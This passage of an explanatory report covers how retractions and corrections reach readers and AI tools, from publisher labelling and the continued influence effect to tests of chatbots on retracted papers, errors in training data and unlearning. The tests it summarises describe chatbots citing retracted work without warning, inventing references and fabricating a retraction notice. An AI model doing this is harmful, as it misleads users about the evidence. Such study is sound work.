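Websites also label retractions inconsistently. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers had a clear label in at least one public version. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from NISO, a US standards body for publishers and libraries, reports that some publishers have used the same identifier for a paper and its retraction notice, and some have deleted a paper's database record instead of updating it. Software that searches for a retraction can then easily miss it.

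No one keeps a full list of the papers that depend on a trial. Citation databases list the papers that mention it, but not which of them used its data in their calculations. To find 847 reviews that had pooled retracted trials, Xu and colleagues had to sift through almost a hundred times as many citations. A guideline that relied on one of those reviews may not cite the retracted trial, so a search for citations of the trial would miss it.

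A nightly check of the papers an AI assistant has cited would have the same gap. If the assistant answered the patient from a guideline based on a review that had pooled the retracted trial, the check would miss the retraction.

Nobody has a clear duty to recheck a review or guideline after a trial it relies on is retracted. COPE's 2019 guidelines said only that articles relying on retracted work "may themselves need to be corrected or retracted". Xu and colleagues expect review authors to check for retractions before publication, but think that later checks would have to be done by the review's users or wait for its next update. A guideline committee could perhaps do that, but a family doctor or a patient can't be expected to trace every trial behind a recommendation.

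### Labels and open data

NISO recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" at the start of a retracted paper's title, including the colon, so that software can distinguish it from a paper about retracted teeth, for example. It also recommends that they watermark the PDF, add the retraction date, link the paper and the retraction notice to each other, and make the notice free to read. Publishers should also send the retraction in machine-readable form to databases that received the original.

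These steps would help a reviewer who is about to use the trial, but the advice is weaker for existing reviews. If a meta-analysis used the trial's data, publishers should notify the people responsible for it only "if feasible", and those people decide what to do next. All of NISO's recommendations are voluntary.

Retraction data became easier to obtain in September 2023, when Crossref, which runs a registry of scholarly papers, bought the Retraction Watch database and released it to the public. At the time, Crossref's own records held about 13,500 retractions and Retraction Watch's about 42,800, according to infoDOCKET (2023). Crossref has since added the Retraction Watch entries to the service that other software uses to read its records, so a tool can find a retraction that the publisher never registered. Each entry shows whether the publisher or Retraction Watch supplied it.

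The combined data still has gaps. Mohasel Arjomandi found 3,205 papers marked as retracted in PubMed but missing from the October 2026 copy of the Retraction Watch database, so a tool should check both. Even accurate labels may not prevent late citations. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers in the sample described in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, yet more than half of the sample had late citations. Some of those citations may be older than the labels.

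### Alerts to authors

Warnings in reference managers such as Zotero come early enough to keep a retracted trial out of a new review. Emails to authors who have already cited a retracted paper come later. In the largest test of these emails, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided almost 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. In early 2024 their program, RetractoBot, delivered 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in one group. Over the following year, the two groups gained new citations at practically the same rate.

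Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had been unaware of all the retractions listed in their email. But the trial measured new citations by anyone, including researchers who had never received an email, so an effect on the recipients alone could have been too small to detect. It did not measure whether recipients corrected their existing papers. DeVito and colleagues suggest that warnings in reference managers may already be reducing citations of retracted papers, though their experiment did not test this.

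### Chain retraction

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, proposes "chain retraction", in which researchers ask journals to retract papers they have written if the studies cited in them turn out to be fraudulent. His Feet of Clay detector searches reference lists for retracted studies. By February 2026, he and other volunteers had identified more than 1.1 million papers that cited about 12,000 such studies, according to Times Higher Education (2026).

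Citing retracted work is, on its own, weak evidence that a paper deserves retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi identified which of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited work that journals had retracted by January 2024. By October 2026, the odds of retraction were about three times as high for those papers as for others from the same journal and year. But journals had retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references. Many of the others were reviews, which may cite retracted work to criticise it.

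Cabanac's proposal makes most sense for a paper whose main finding does not hold without the fraudulent study. For a meta-analysis, retraction is often excessive. In about four-fifths of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated, neither the direction nor the significance of the result changed. A notice with the recalculated result would be more useful to a guideline committee than retracting the whole review, and the recalculation would also identify the minority of reviews that need retracting.

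### Checking trials before pooling them

The most encouraging result comes from reviewers who checked trials themselves instead of waiting for journals to act. Mo and colleagues describe how Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, reviewed trials of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors gave to patients with Covid-19. The reviewers checked each trial for retraction, advance registration, ethics approval and plausible results before including it. In the first update, these checks excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials and materially changed the conclusions. The remaining evidence showed no clear reduction in deaths.

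This is one review of an unusually controversial drug, and the checks take time. They also cannot catch a trial if it looks sound at the time and a journal retracts it years later. Half of the trials in VITALITY took more than 21 months to retract, and a quarter took over seven years. Reviewers would therefore have to repeat at least the retraction check after publishing their review. Software could easily do that check if each review came with a machine-readable list of the trials in its calculations, and each guideline with a list of the reviews behind its recommendations. A person would still have to redo the analysis and decide whether to change the advice.

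## Readers who have seen the correction: the continued influence effect

Suppose the patient reads about the retraction, understands it and accepts it. The trial may still make the supplement seem better to the patient than it did before March. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with invented news stories.

### The warehouse-fire experiment

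In the standard experiment, participants read a report about an event such as a warehouse fire. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) outline the steps in *Did he or didn’t he?*:

1. An early passage blames the fire on flammable materials that someone had stored carelessly.
2. A later passage withdraws that claim.
3. Participants answer inference questions, such as why the fire spread so quickly.

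The question does not mention the materials, so participants who bring them up are still reasoning from the withdrawn claim. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* that people often do this even when they remember the retraction.

Some people would blame flammable materials for a warehouse fire without any prompting, so researchers compare three groups. The first reads the story without the false claim, the second reads it with the claim, and the third reads both the claim and a retraction. Suppose the groups mention the materials an average of one, six and three times, respectively. The claim then produced five extra mentions and the retraction removed three of them, leaving a continued influence effect of two mentions.

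Sally Chan's team (2017) and Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) each pooled many such experiments in a meta-analysis. Both found that corrections do not fully correct beliefs, as Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis report in *Retractions*. The experiments covered subjects including news stories, advertising and scientific retractions.

*Countering False Beliefs* (Chan, Jones and Albarracín, 2017) describes an experiment on scientific retractions that closely resembles the supplement case. Tobias Greitemeyer told participants about a hypothesis that a published study appeared to support, then told them that the study had been retracted. They still believed the hypothesis more than a control group did, apparently because they had thought of their own reasons why it might be true. The patient could do the same. If they decided in March that the supplement must work by curbing appetite, that idea does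 not depend on the trial, and they could easily keep believing it after seeing the correction.

### Why the old claim survives

One explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction. Both the claim and the correction stay in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically and the correction takes effort to recall. The effect is stronger when the claim is more familiar and when people remember the correction less well, which supports this explanation.

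Another explanation is that people fail to update their understanding of the event. Readers build a situation model, a mental account of what happened and why. In the fire story, the flammable materials explain both how the fire started and why it spread. A correction that removes them leaves both unexplained, and people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one.

Both explanations could be true, and much of the evidence fits either. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to distinguish between them by varying when readers learned whom to trust. Their 435 participants read about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in a river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each reporter was described either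 as a journalist, with an example of their accurate reporting, or as a blogger, with an example of their misleading people. Half the participants learned this just before reading each reporter's statement. The others learned it only after they had read the statement and answered questions about their understanding of the event.

Both halves received the information about the reporters well before the final test, which came after a 45-minute break, but it influenced only the people who had it while they were reading. If the effect arose only at retrieval, the information should have influenced everyone's answers to some extent. Among those who had it while reading, a credible first reporter made the false claim more persistent, and a credible second reporter made it less persistent by about the same amount. Participants' understanding of the event straight after the retraction also predicted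 how strongly they blamed the company later.

These results favour the model-updating explanation but leave some effects unexplained. Participants' measured understanding of the event accounted for only part of the second reporter's credibility effect on their final answers. Their first understanding also continued to influence their answers after they had revised it, as if they had kept both versions. Hey and colleagues accept that people who learned about the reporters late may have failed to recall the information, though they think this unlikely. The study also used only one story.

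If the finding holds outside the laboratory, an assistant should name the journal at the start of a correction, because the patient may make little use of it at the end.

### Replacing the old claim

If people keep relying on the old claim because the correction leaves a gap in the story, filling that gap should weaken the claim's influence. In the fire story, researchers fill it by telling participants that arson caused the fire. Mickelberg and colleagues describe such a replacement as eliminating the continued influence effect, whereas Hey and colleagues report that some of the effect often remains. It is safer to expect a replacement to reduce the effect than to eliminate it.

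Similarly, in the meta-analysis by Chan's team, corrections that supplied new, credible information worked better than those that merely labelled the old information wrong. False beliefs persisted more when people were likely to think of explanations for them, and corrections worked better when people were likely to argue against the false claim. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a single experiment that varied only the wording. Even so, it supports giving readers enough detail to see for themselves what was wrong.

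Corrections that remind people of the old claim tend to reduce its influence more than corrections that leave it out, probably because the reminder makes the conflict between the two accounts easier to notice. Wong and colleagues find little support in earlier research for a "familiarity backfire effect", in which repeating the old claim makes it more familiar and therefore more believable. They also tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading news stories. The students put more effort into reading corrections than ordinary updates, but they read faster overall when a correction included a reminder. The researchers take this as a sign that the reminder helped the students connect the new information with the old.

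Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq could make people believe those claims more strongly. Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate this backfire effect, according to Gonçalves and colleagues, so fear of it is a poor reason for a company to keep quiet about an error.

### Impressions of people

A retracted claim about a person does not always continue to influence people's impressions of them. Mickelberg and colleagues gave participants 27 statements about a man called John, most of them mundane, such as that he sang in the car. In the first of three experiments, one statement accused him of having an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later one retracted the accusation. The researchers also mentioned that John and his wife had met a marriage therapist, so that the affair would fit with something else in the story.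 Each experiment used a different accusation. The retracted accusation still influenced impressions of John in one experiment, but participants discounted it fully in the other two.

Other studies did find a lasting effect. People still judged a patient more negatively after a diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression was retracted. A false report that a politician had accepted donations from a convicted felon still lowered opinions of the politician after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the opposing party. These effects may have lasted because the claims matched what participants already believed about mental illness or the other party, although Mickelberg and colleagues leave the cause open. If so, a patient who already believed in supplements might find the retracted trial harder to disregard than a sceptic would.

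### A retraction compared with new evidence

In experiments with news stories, it is hard to say how far a retraction should change someone's mind. It may be rational to suspect a company that one reporter accused and another cleared more than a company that nobody accused. Likewise, the patient should only return to what they believed before hearing of the trial.

Gonçalves and colleagues, writing in the *Review of Economic Studies*, avoided this difficulty by asking about coloured balls, for which they could calculate the correct answer. At the start of each round, the computer chose a "truth ball" that was equally likely to be yellow or blue and put it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants saw the colour of each ball drawn from the box, but not whether it was the truth ball, and each ball went back before the next draw. After each draw, they estimated the probability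 that the truth ball was yellow. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a higher payment.

After two draws, participants either saw another draw or learned whether a randomly chosen earlier draw had been the truth ball or noise. A draw counted as retracted when participants learned it had been noise.

Three of the five balls in the box are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, but only two are if it is blue. One yellow draw therefore raises the probability of a yellow truth ball from 50% to 60%, and a blue draw then brings it back to 50%. If the participant now learns that the blue draw was noise, that draw no longer counts and the probability returns to 60%. A second yellow draw instead of the retraction would have raised the probability by the same 10 percentage points, because one of the two yellows would cancel out the blue.

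Among the 366 participants in the main version of the experiment, a new draw moved beliefs by 7.4 percentage points on average. An equivalent retraction moved them by 3.7 points less, or about half as much.

The continued influence effect therefore can't be due only to gaps in stories, since this experiment had no story. Participants also had no political loyalties to defend, and the earlier draws stayed on the screen. Gonçalves and colleagues propose that retractions are harder to reason about because a retraction is evidence about a draw, which is itself evidence about the truth ball. People have to work out how the draw affected their belief and then undo that effect.

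Several results fit this explanation. Participants took 6–10% longer to respond to retractions, made larger errors and gave more variable answers. When the retraction concerned the most recent draw, they only had to return to their previous estimate, and the shortfall fell to 35–40%. They also responded less to the next draw after a retraction. Telling participants to ignore retracted draws did not solve the problem.

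The patient's task is harder than the one with the balls, because they have to recall a three-month-old answer and estimate how much it persuaded them. An assistant could help by stating what the remaining evidence supports. If a sound trial has since found no benefit, the assistant should report that result too, because direct evidence will probably change the patient's mind more than the retraction alone.

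### When a chatbot corrects itself

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's mistake. Participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed to be friendly. Between rounds of small talk, Drew made false statements about health, such as the claim that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants then received a correction from Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot introduced as an expert called Dr. Kerry.

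The table shows the average results. All the ratings used seven-point scales, and the last two columns are ratings of Drew.

| Source of the correction | Fall in false belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections reduced false belief by similar amounts, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, but their statistics imply that they analysed about 102, or about 34 per group. With groups that small, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. They also measured belief in the same session, so the results don't show whether the corrections lasted.

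Participants trusted Drew more when it corrected itself than when someone else pointed out its error. Some saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty, or as evidence that Drew was learning. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility, but they can't show this because they had no group in which Drew made no mistake or in which its mistake went uncorrected, and participants rated its credibility only at the end. Drew may well have lost some trust by admitting the error, as the CBC did with its retraction, but less than when someone else corrected it.

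Sen and Lee cite an earlier study that includes one of the missing comparisons. In it, people rated AI agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and capable than agents that made none. The agents in that study were helping with tasks and had not built a friendly relationship with the user first.

When Drew corrected itself, participants who had told it more about themselves tended to change their beliefs more. This pattern was absent when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the web page. Sen and Lee therefore recommend that designers build rapport before a chatbot needs to correct itself. This advice carries a risk, because research they cite suggests that a social connection makes users more susceptible to a chatbot's misinformation. It would be safer to have the assistant deliver its own corrections without making it friendlier.

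### Users who never learn that an answer was wrong

Users can't adjust their trust in an assistant if they never find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an adviser is unreliable when they aren't told the right answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser.

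On the first four questions, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Some participants received the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Participants learned the correct answers | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
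|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two experiments ended with a question participants had been unsure about. The third ended with one they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser had to talk them out of a firm and correct belief. The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.

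Without feedback, people followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had always been right. In the second experiment, participants were somewhat suspicious of the unreliable adviser, rating it as wrong more often than the reliable one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they were just as likely to take its advice. Across the experiments, trust tended to start high and fall only when feedback exposed mistakes.

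Feedback did not fully protect participants either. In the first experiment, 61% accepted the adviser's answer to the fifth question even though they had just learned that its previous four answers were wrong. Participants could not tell whether those errors were honest mistakes or deliberate deception.

Jones and colleagues instructed the advisers to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible, so an assistant that makes an honest mistake may be less convincing. The participants in these three experiments were students at one US university and were not paid for correct answers. On the other hand, an adviser that is always wrong should be much easier to catch than an assistant that is wrong only occasionally.

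A company can provide the missing feedback with a correction notice. The patient learns something about the supplement and, if the assistant made the error, about how far to trust the assistant. A silent edit provides neither kind of information. But the feedback in these experiments arrived immediately after each answer, and the patient may learn less from a notice that arrives three months later.

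Companies benefit if, as Sen and Lee found, users trust an assistant more after it corrects itself, but the extra trust benefits users only if the assistant is good at catching its mistakes. An assistant that admits one error in fifty could seem honest without correcting the other forty-nine.

### Rewriting the supplement correction

A bare correction to the patient might read: "Correction: the journal has retracted the trial mentioned in your March conversation." This is accurate, but the patient has to remember what the trial found, guess why the journal retracted it, and work out what to believe now. A version that follows the evidence could read:

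> The journal that published the supplement trial has retracted it. In March, this assistant told you that people in the trial lost more weight if they took the supplement. That result is no longer reliable, because statisticians who checked the data found irregularities and could not reproduce it. We have found no other trial of the supplement, so we now have no trial evidence that it works. The retraction does not show that it fails, so it might still work. If you have lost weight since March, changes in your diet or activity could explain it.

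The first sentence names the journal, so the patient knows from the start who is behind the correction. The next two remind the patient of the old claim before ruling it out, like the more effective corrections that Wong and colleagues describe. The problems with the data help explain how a trial could report a benefit that may not exist, which fills the gap left when its result is discarded.

The message then spells out the reasoning that participants in the ball experiment found difficult. It states where the evidence now stands, without implying that the supplement is useless. The last sentence gives another explanation for something the patient may have taken as proof that the supplement works. Chan and colleagues also recommend distinguishing honest error from fraud, so the message should include any finding the journal made on this.

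Corrections of errors and superseded information are easier to word, because the trial's real result or the new dose can replace the old claim. A retraction often leaves nothing to replace the old claim with, so its correction needs the most careful wording.

None of these experiments tested the rewritten message as a whole, and its length may put some people off reading it. A company could test this by randomly sending some users the bare version and others the fuller one, then asking both groups a week later whether they would recommend the supplement to a friend. Like the question about why the fire spread, this one would show whether users were still relying on the trial, without reminding them of it.

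## Retracted papers and corrected laws in AI models' answers

An assistant can send the patient that correction only if it, or the company behind it, has learned of the retraction. Giving a correct answer to the next person who asks about the supplement depends on the same information. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI models have such information by asking them about retracted papers.

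### Tests on retracted papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in September 2024. They chose 217 papers with heavy coverage in the press, on Wikipedia and on social media, because a model was most likely to have learned about a famous retraction. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the others had corrections, replacements or published concerns. The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the paper's quality. They did not ask about retraction directly "because that's not what a user would do," Thelwall said in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

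None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or any other relevant problem, and 73% of the papers averaged between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". Two further papers, included by mistake with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, averaged 1.01 and 1.13 on a scale that runs up to 4. The model therefore marked a paper down when the notice was in its context, but showed almost no sign of having learned about the other retractions.

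The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the answers described the claim as true, partly true or in line with research. Some of those answers may have been right, but one claim the model supported, about the earliest known cheetah species, rested on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

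Larger chatbots did better in 2025. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the article gives both figures). Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, but this doesn't show that it avoids retracted papers, because it invented references in 82 answers.

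*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, summarises this result by saying that the three chatbots used 84 of the 93 papers. That figure seems to count every paper that at least one chatbot used, including those that came with a warning.

Chatbots can also wrongly label papers as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, fifty were his unretracted papers, and the rest were by other authors called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, which suggests that they were judging partly by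 his reputation. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to advice such as "worth double-checking".

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, ten of them highly cited and five recently retracted. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. They asked every question twice.

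| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in overview or list without warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repeat (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

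An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction was scored as wrong. But a tool that never mentioned the paper passed the first two questions, even if it had no retraction data.

The three tools at the bottom of the table are products for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools search their own databases, which their makers do not regularly update with retractions. Consensus's record supports this. According to a September 2025 MIT Technology Review article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers in an earlier test. Its cofounder, Christian Salem, admitted that "we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". The company then added data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August the tool cited only five of the 21. Labenbacher and colleagues list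 the July version, so they may have tested it just before it improved.

Models that cannot search still do badly at recognising retractions, even when asked directly. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, on 161 of the famous papers from the earlier study, all retracted before October 2023. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models often answered that the title and abstract mentioned no retraction, as if they had only looked for a notice in the text. When they did recognise a retraction, they usually got the details wrong.

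False alarms were rare, with 55 in about 49,000 answers about the full text of sound papers. In one, a model wrote an entire retraction notice for a mathematics paper, with the wrong journal's name and a false finding of copied text.

The models also could not work out which papers deserved retraction by reading them, so someone has to supply that information. When Thelwall asked the same three models to look for clear errors of method in the sound papers, they reported errors in most of them.

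The tasks differed between these tests, so the results can't show a steady rate of improvement. They suggest that access to retraction data matters more than the age of the model. The newest models tested came out in 2025, so current assistants with search may well do better.

### Excluding, down-ranking or flagging

A tool with retraction data can leave retracted papers out, rank them lower, or show them with a warning. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay compared these approaches in several search-based tools. Tay tested the tools with a widely discussed retracted paper on academic mentoring and another whose retraction had attracted little attention.

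Scopus AI left the famous paper out. Elicit and Ai2 Scholar QA described the paper and mentioned its retraction, while four other tools summarised it without a warning. Ai2 Scholar QA gave no warning about the obscure paper, probably because its warning about the famous one had come from other articles' comments. Undermind missed the famous retraction but caught the obscure one, because the obscure paper's title in Undermind's data included the word "RETRACTED". The Deep Research modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the whole web, caught both.

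Tay struggled to get SciSpace, Elicit or the scite assistant to bring up the obscure paper at all, and suspects that some of these tools rank retracted papers lower. The famous paper had appeared easily, perhaps because its many citations outweighed the penalty. If so, down-ranking is least effective against famous retracted papers, which people are most likely to ask about.

Tay recommends leaving retracted papers out by default, with an option to show them, clearly marked. Labenbacher and colleagues accept either approach for research tools but prefer that general assistants flag retracted papers, because these papers still matter to people studying the history or methods of science.

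The patient has a stronger reason to want the flag. If they ask again in June and the assistant leaves out the trial, the effect is much like a silent edit, because they saw the March answer. The new answer may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why it differs from the earlier one. The patient could easily conclude that the assistant had forgotten the trial, and keep relying on its findings.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that would make such tools easier to compare:

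Score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all papers cited as support)

If an answer relies on 20 papers and one is retracted but not flagged, the answer scores 0.95. Most questions don't involve a retracted paper, so a high average would mean little, and the test should concentrate on disputed topics. A tool that explains a retraction and one that silently drops the paper both score 1, so a fuller test would also ask about the retracted paper by name.

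Uploaded files are a separate problem, because they do not pass through the tool's search. A PDF saved before the retraction carries no notice of it. Tay uploaded a retracted paper to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, and all three summarised it without a warning. They also gave no warning about a copy with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages, unless Tay asked about its status. Tay recommends that the tool extract the paper's identifier from the file and look it up in a retraction database, as it should for any paper it cites.

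For now, users have to do much of the checking themselves. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from MSK Library at a cancer centre in New York, found that SciSpace, Consensus and Elicit handled retracted work inconsistently. It advises researchers to check important papers in PubMed or the Retraction Watch database, which few patients would know how to do.

### Corrected errors in training data

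Models may miss corrections because the text they learn from leaves them out. For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Sébastien Gracia searched four public collections of training text for errors that an official body had already corrected, including errors in EU laws and Internet standards as well as retracted papers. The EU corrects a law by publishing a corrigendum, which gives the right wording but leaves the original text unchanged. The publisher of Internet standards similarly keeps a list of verified errors.

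| Corrected material | Where Gracia looked | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws | A legal training dataset | The wrong wording for 1,989 of 2,082 testable corrections (95.5%) |
| EU laws | Web pages in French and Italian | Copies of at least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors (7.0%) |
| Internet standards | A sample of English web pages | Copies of at least 60 of 2,321 corrected errors (2.6%) |
| Retracted papers | A collection of scientific papers | About 12,200 papers, 79% with no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection |

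Some of the legal errors matter. The French version of a directive on working hours in road transport originally required records to be kept for one year, later corrected to two. In a random sample of 100 errors from the legal dataset, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the rule. Without scope, the most debatable category, the number falls to 20.

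Errors like these are hard for a user to catch because the original law contains the same mistake. The user would have to check the assistant's answer against the corrigendum, or an official version that incorporates it, to see that the answer is wrong.

Gracia then wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and put them to five models without supplying any documents. In 57% of the 295 answers, the model gave neither the old version nor the corrected one. When it gave one of them, it gave the old version 45% of the time. A model admitted only once that it didn't know the answer. All five models wrongly answered that a certain test on plastics in contact with food was optional, as the uncorrected law had stated.

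Gracia directly tested whether faulty training data makes models favour uncorrected wording, and found no effect. The test compared a model trained on legal text that included the faulty dataset with the general model it was built from. If the training data were the cause, the legal model should have favoured the uncorrected wording more often, but it did so in 53.0% of pairs, against 54.6% for the general model. The study therefore shows that the errors are in the data and that models sometimes repeat them, but not that the data causes the repetition.

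### Showing a model both versions

Gracia showed the same five models each original passage together with its corrected version, in both orders, and asked which one applied.

| What the model saw | How often it chose the corrected passage |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| The passages, the name of the law, and labels with dates ("original text" and "corrigendum") | 92.9% |

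When labels showed which version was in force, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time. Without labels, the larger models had no reliable way to tell and mostly chose whichever passage came second.

This was an easy test, as Gracia acknowledges, because the question told the models that one passage came from a corrigendum and the label identified which. In Tay's experiment with the stamped PDF, where the user just wanted a summary, the models did not mention the label on the page. A label therefore seems to be enough for a model that has been asked which version applies, but a model doing another task may also need an instruction to report the label.

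Another weakness is that a single AI model, Claude, made all the readings and judgements in the study. A law student reviewed the legal examples and a few answers, but no person reviewed the rest. Several of the study's quality checks failed, and Gracia had to change or replace some of the measurements. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject, as co-founder of a company that develops the study's measurement tool. These problems affect the side-by-side result least, because scoring it only required reading whether a model answered A or B.

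### Removing a claim from the weights

Labels leave the old claim in the model's weights. A developer might prefer to remove it, which researchers call unlearning. With no entry to delete, the developer writes questions about the claim and trains the model to make its old answers less likely. This can damage related knowledge, so the developer usually also trains the model to keep its answers to other questions. The training looks for weights that minimise:

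average log p(old answer) + λ × average [−log p(answer to keep)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer. The first average is over the questions to forget, and the second is over the questions to keep. A larger λ gives more weight to keeping other knowledge.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether training a model to forget a claim removes the claim or only the answers to particular questions. One of their three datasets contained 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. The researchers wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claims, the model should have done worse on both sets.

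The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on the first set. The researchers tried two methods, gradient difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO), both with extra training to protect other knowledge. The last column is MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Training | First set | Second set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | None | 88% | 85% | 59% |
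| OLMo 3 7B | Gradient difference | 45% | 78% | 59% |
| OLMo 3 7B | NPO | 63% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 33% | 13% | 51% |

In most cases, the models forgot mainly the answers to the questions used in training. A user who worded the question differently would probably still have received the retracted claim. But training OLMo on the second set with gradient difference also reduced its score on the first set from 88% to 55%.

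With NPO, Llama gave far fewer correct answers to both sets, but its general knowledge score fell by 14 percentage points. Its score of 13% on the second set is suspiciously low, because the questions offered a choice of answers and a model that had only forgotten the claims could have done better by guessing. Llama may have learned to avoid the expected answers, or lost some of its ability to answer such questions.

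The experiments used two small models and one broad family of methods, so larger models or different techniques might give better results.

A developer can instead teach the model the right answer. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a small model on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then retrained it on the true ones. Afterwards it preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons.

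They then used the model's answers in a guessing game. The model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cards. With the retrained model, the rule picked the right capital 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With models that had the same retraining but had never learned the false capitals, it was right 88.4% of the time.

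This result comes from three runs in which false statements had entirely replaced the true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu mixed true and false statements in the original training, which is probably closer to what happens on the web, the retrained model still reached 82.7%. The damage may therefore be much smaller in practice, but a developer who checks a repair only by asking the direct question could miss it.

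Checking for one wrong detail can be misleading too. Tian and Rizoiu trained another model on Facebook posts that exaggerated the role of arson in Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed more than 180 arrests for arson, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The model repeated the claim of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers but gave the figure of 183 in only seven, so a search for that figure would have missed the other eight.

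### Generated errors that return as sources

Even a model with perfect weights can repeat an error it finds in another model's article. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated small communities in which AI models wrote short articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate reports. From the third of five rounds, some writers received articles from the previous round among their sources, while others received the same amount of outside material instead. The simulation covered 12 facts and four models.

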